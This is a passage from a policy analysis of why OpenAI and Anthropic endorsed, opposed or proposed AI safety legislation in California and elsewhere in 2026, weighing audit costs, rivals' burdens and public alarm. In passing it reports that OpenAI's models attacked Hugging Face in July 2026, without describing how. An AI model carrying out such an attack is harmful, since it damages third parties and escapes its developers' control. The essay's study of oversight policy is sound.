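| Companies favour rules that burden rivals | Once they have paid most of the cost themselves | It adds duties that rivals are less ready to meet |
| Public alarm changed companies' interests | After the incidents of mid-2026 | It gets stronger |

Companies may have supported some bills because the bills required little of them. SB 53 fits this explanation very well, because Anthropic endorsed it just after it lost its audit requirement. OpenAI's late support for SB 813 also fits, because that bill does not require developers to do anything.

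Illinois is a harder case because its audits are compulsory, but they are cheap by industry standards. The auditing institute AVERI estimates that a months-long audit costs $1 million or more, and $1 million is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which the Illinois law begins to apply. The developer also writes the safety plan that the auditor checks. The main drawback for the developer is the risk that an auditor will find a violation, and a developer that expects to follow its plan may not worry much about that.

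Anthropic's position in Massachusetts fits badly with the idea that it wants only weak rules, because assessments of catastrophic risk three times a year would be far more demanding than a yearly compliance audit. Anthropic also gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports. Such a large donation suggests that Anthropic wants these laws, but it does not prove that its motives are selfless, since the spending could also benefit a company that sells itself as the safe choice.

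Company support may have helped win votes for bills that impose real duties, and Illinois is the best example. OpenAI's support was public by 20 May, and the Legislature had passed the bill by 27 May with the audit duty intact. A legislator who feared driving AI companies away could point out that two of the largest had agreed to the rules. The dates don't show whether the bill would have passed without the companies' support.

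OpenAI cannot have won any legislative votes for SB 813, but Anthropic might have. Seven senators voted against the bill in January and none did in August. The simplest explanation is that the August version did much less. If Anthropic's support helped, it helped pass a voluntary credential, which is a much smaller achievement than imposing a duty.

**Burdens on rivals.** In August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by making developers monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing and meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. OpenAI had already adopted similar safeguards itself, at what it called "great cost" to its research.

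Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, but that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which weakens the moat argument. A small start-up would be exempt unless legislators lowered the threshold. The rules could still burden OpenAI's large competitors, particularly any that had not yet built similar monitoring. If the monitoring works, the public would benefit, even if OpenAI also gains.

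California's auditor laws do not fit this explanation well because they place no duties on developers. The laws may burden small evaluators more than large accounting firms, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not compete with evaluators.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but after the July attack it asked for a stricter version and then endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four bills in the past. He said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities, and did not mention public opinion.

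Public opinion may have mattered anyway. In the week of the endorsement, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of racing ahead irresponsibly. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that Congress reacted more broadly than it had to earlier warnings. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said in response that he was working on a bill with the Senate majority leader and a Democrat. A company that expects strict federal rules has good reason to look cooperative and to help shape them.

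But some of the important shifts came too early for the July attack to explain them. OpenAI supported the Illinois audits in May. Anthropic had been moving towards mandatory testing for more than two years:

- In March 2024 it predicted that third-party testing would become a legal requirement but said it was not obvious what form would be appropriate.
- In August 2024 it gave cautious support to SB 1047 but was concerned that the Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for private auditors, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).
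- In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aeroplanes and called for a power to block those that fail safety tests.
- By August 2026 it had endorsed two bills that put the same agency in charge of auditors, though mostly without binding requirements for developers.

This explanation also fits poorly with the changes to SB 813, because McNerney removed the bill's standards on 24 August, about a month after the Hugging Face attack became public. Alarm may have made companies more willing to support regulation without strengthening this bill.

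The light demands of SB 53 and SB 813 best explain the companies' positions on them. They do not explain why Anthropic supports much stricter rules elsewhere. The growing power of AI models is a more convincing reason for that than any single incident. OpenAI's later shift seems to reflect a mixture of real concern, public pressure and a wish to shape rules it now considers inevitable. The claim that the two developers gutted SB 813 has the least support, since trade groups publicly asked for the changes and neither developer did.

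### What an endorsement leaves out

A company's endorsement shows that it would rather be seen supporting a bill than opposing it, but not which provisions it likes, what changes it sought in private, or whether it would have supported a stronger version. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would back serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed," so we cannot tell from his support for SB 813 whether OpenAI welcomed or regretted the removal of the standards.

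People can also misunderstand what a company has endorsed. Gizmodo cautioned its readers that the new laws were "well-liked by the AI industry", which is fair for the two developers, but BSA and TechNet opposed SB 813. The same article says that SB 813 creates the standards commission. Its readers would have concluded that OpenAI had approved a new state body, but OpenAI endorsed the bill only after the commission had been removed from it.

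Developers could clear up much of this by publishing the amendments they request. California could also require its committee analyses to name whoever requested each change, instead of attributing changes to unnamed stakeholders.

### Proposals the companies wrote themselves

A company's own proposals reveal more than its endorsements, because nobody else chose the terms. In October 2026 both companies wrote to Newsom about his plans for further legislation. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's letter, which went well beyond the laws it had endorsed in August:

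- Developers would pay into a fund that the state manages, instead of paying their evaluators directly.
- Officials would rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and their record of finding risks.
- The state could require each developer to use at least one highly rated evaluator, or assign one by lottery or rotation.
- Evaluators could report dangers to the state attorney general, who could ask a court to suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

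The proposal is close to the design that reduced false reports in Gujarat, since it would change both who pays the evaluator and who chooses it. A company that wanted friendly evaluators would be unlikely to suggest a lottery. The proposal's weakness is that state officials could choose to require only a highly rated evaluator, and developers could then still pick the most lenient one on the list.

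OpenAI's letter, sent about a week earlier, supported shutdown controls and independent auditors inside companies, but did not propose letting a government block a dangerous model. OpenAI therefore seems more willing to let outsiders audit its work than to let them block its models.

The letter makes Anthropic's record look more consistent than it is. Before the letter became public, Politico had reported on the company's draft federal bill, which would override some state safety laws and has weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi concluded that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about weak enforcement against everyone, and quoted Ketan Ramakrishnan, who called the draft "astonishingly bad".

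Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, saying Anthropic deserved some credit because proposing the bill was "more than other frontier labs have done". He thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, such as having auditors work continuously, although press accounts had described periodic reviews. He also suggested an innocent reason for the weaker emergency powers: a president might abuse them against a company he disliked. Anthropic has reason to fear this, since the government forced it to withdraw its best models in June.

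Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law". Thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as promising to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators. The promise matters for California because a broad federal override could undo the evaluator rules Anthropic was asking Newsom to adopt.

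Thezvi's complaint about the draft is fair, because companies usually ask for the most in a first draft and Congress was likely to weaken the bill further. But critics who treat the draft as Anthropic's true position and the letter as public relations are choosing the evidence that suits them. Anthropic may have thought that a Republican Congress would pass only a modest bill and that California would go further.

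When California legislators start introducing bills on 7 December, they could test how serious the October letter was by proposing the state-run fund and requiring officials to assign evaluators by lottery. Anthropic would then have to decide whether to support a bill that makes it pay for evaluators it can't choose, and OpenAI would have to take a position too.
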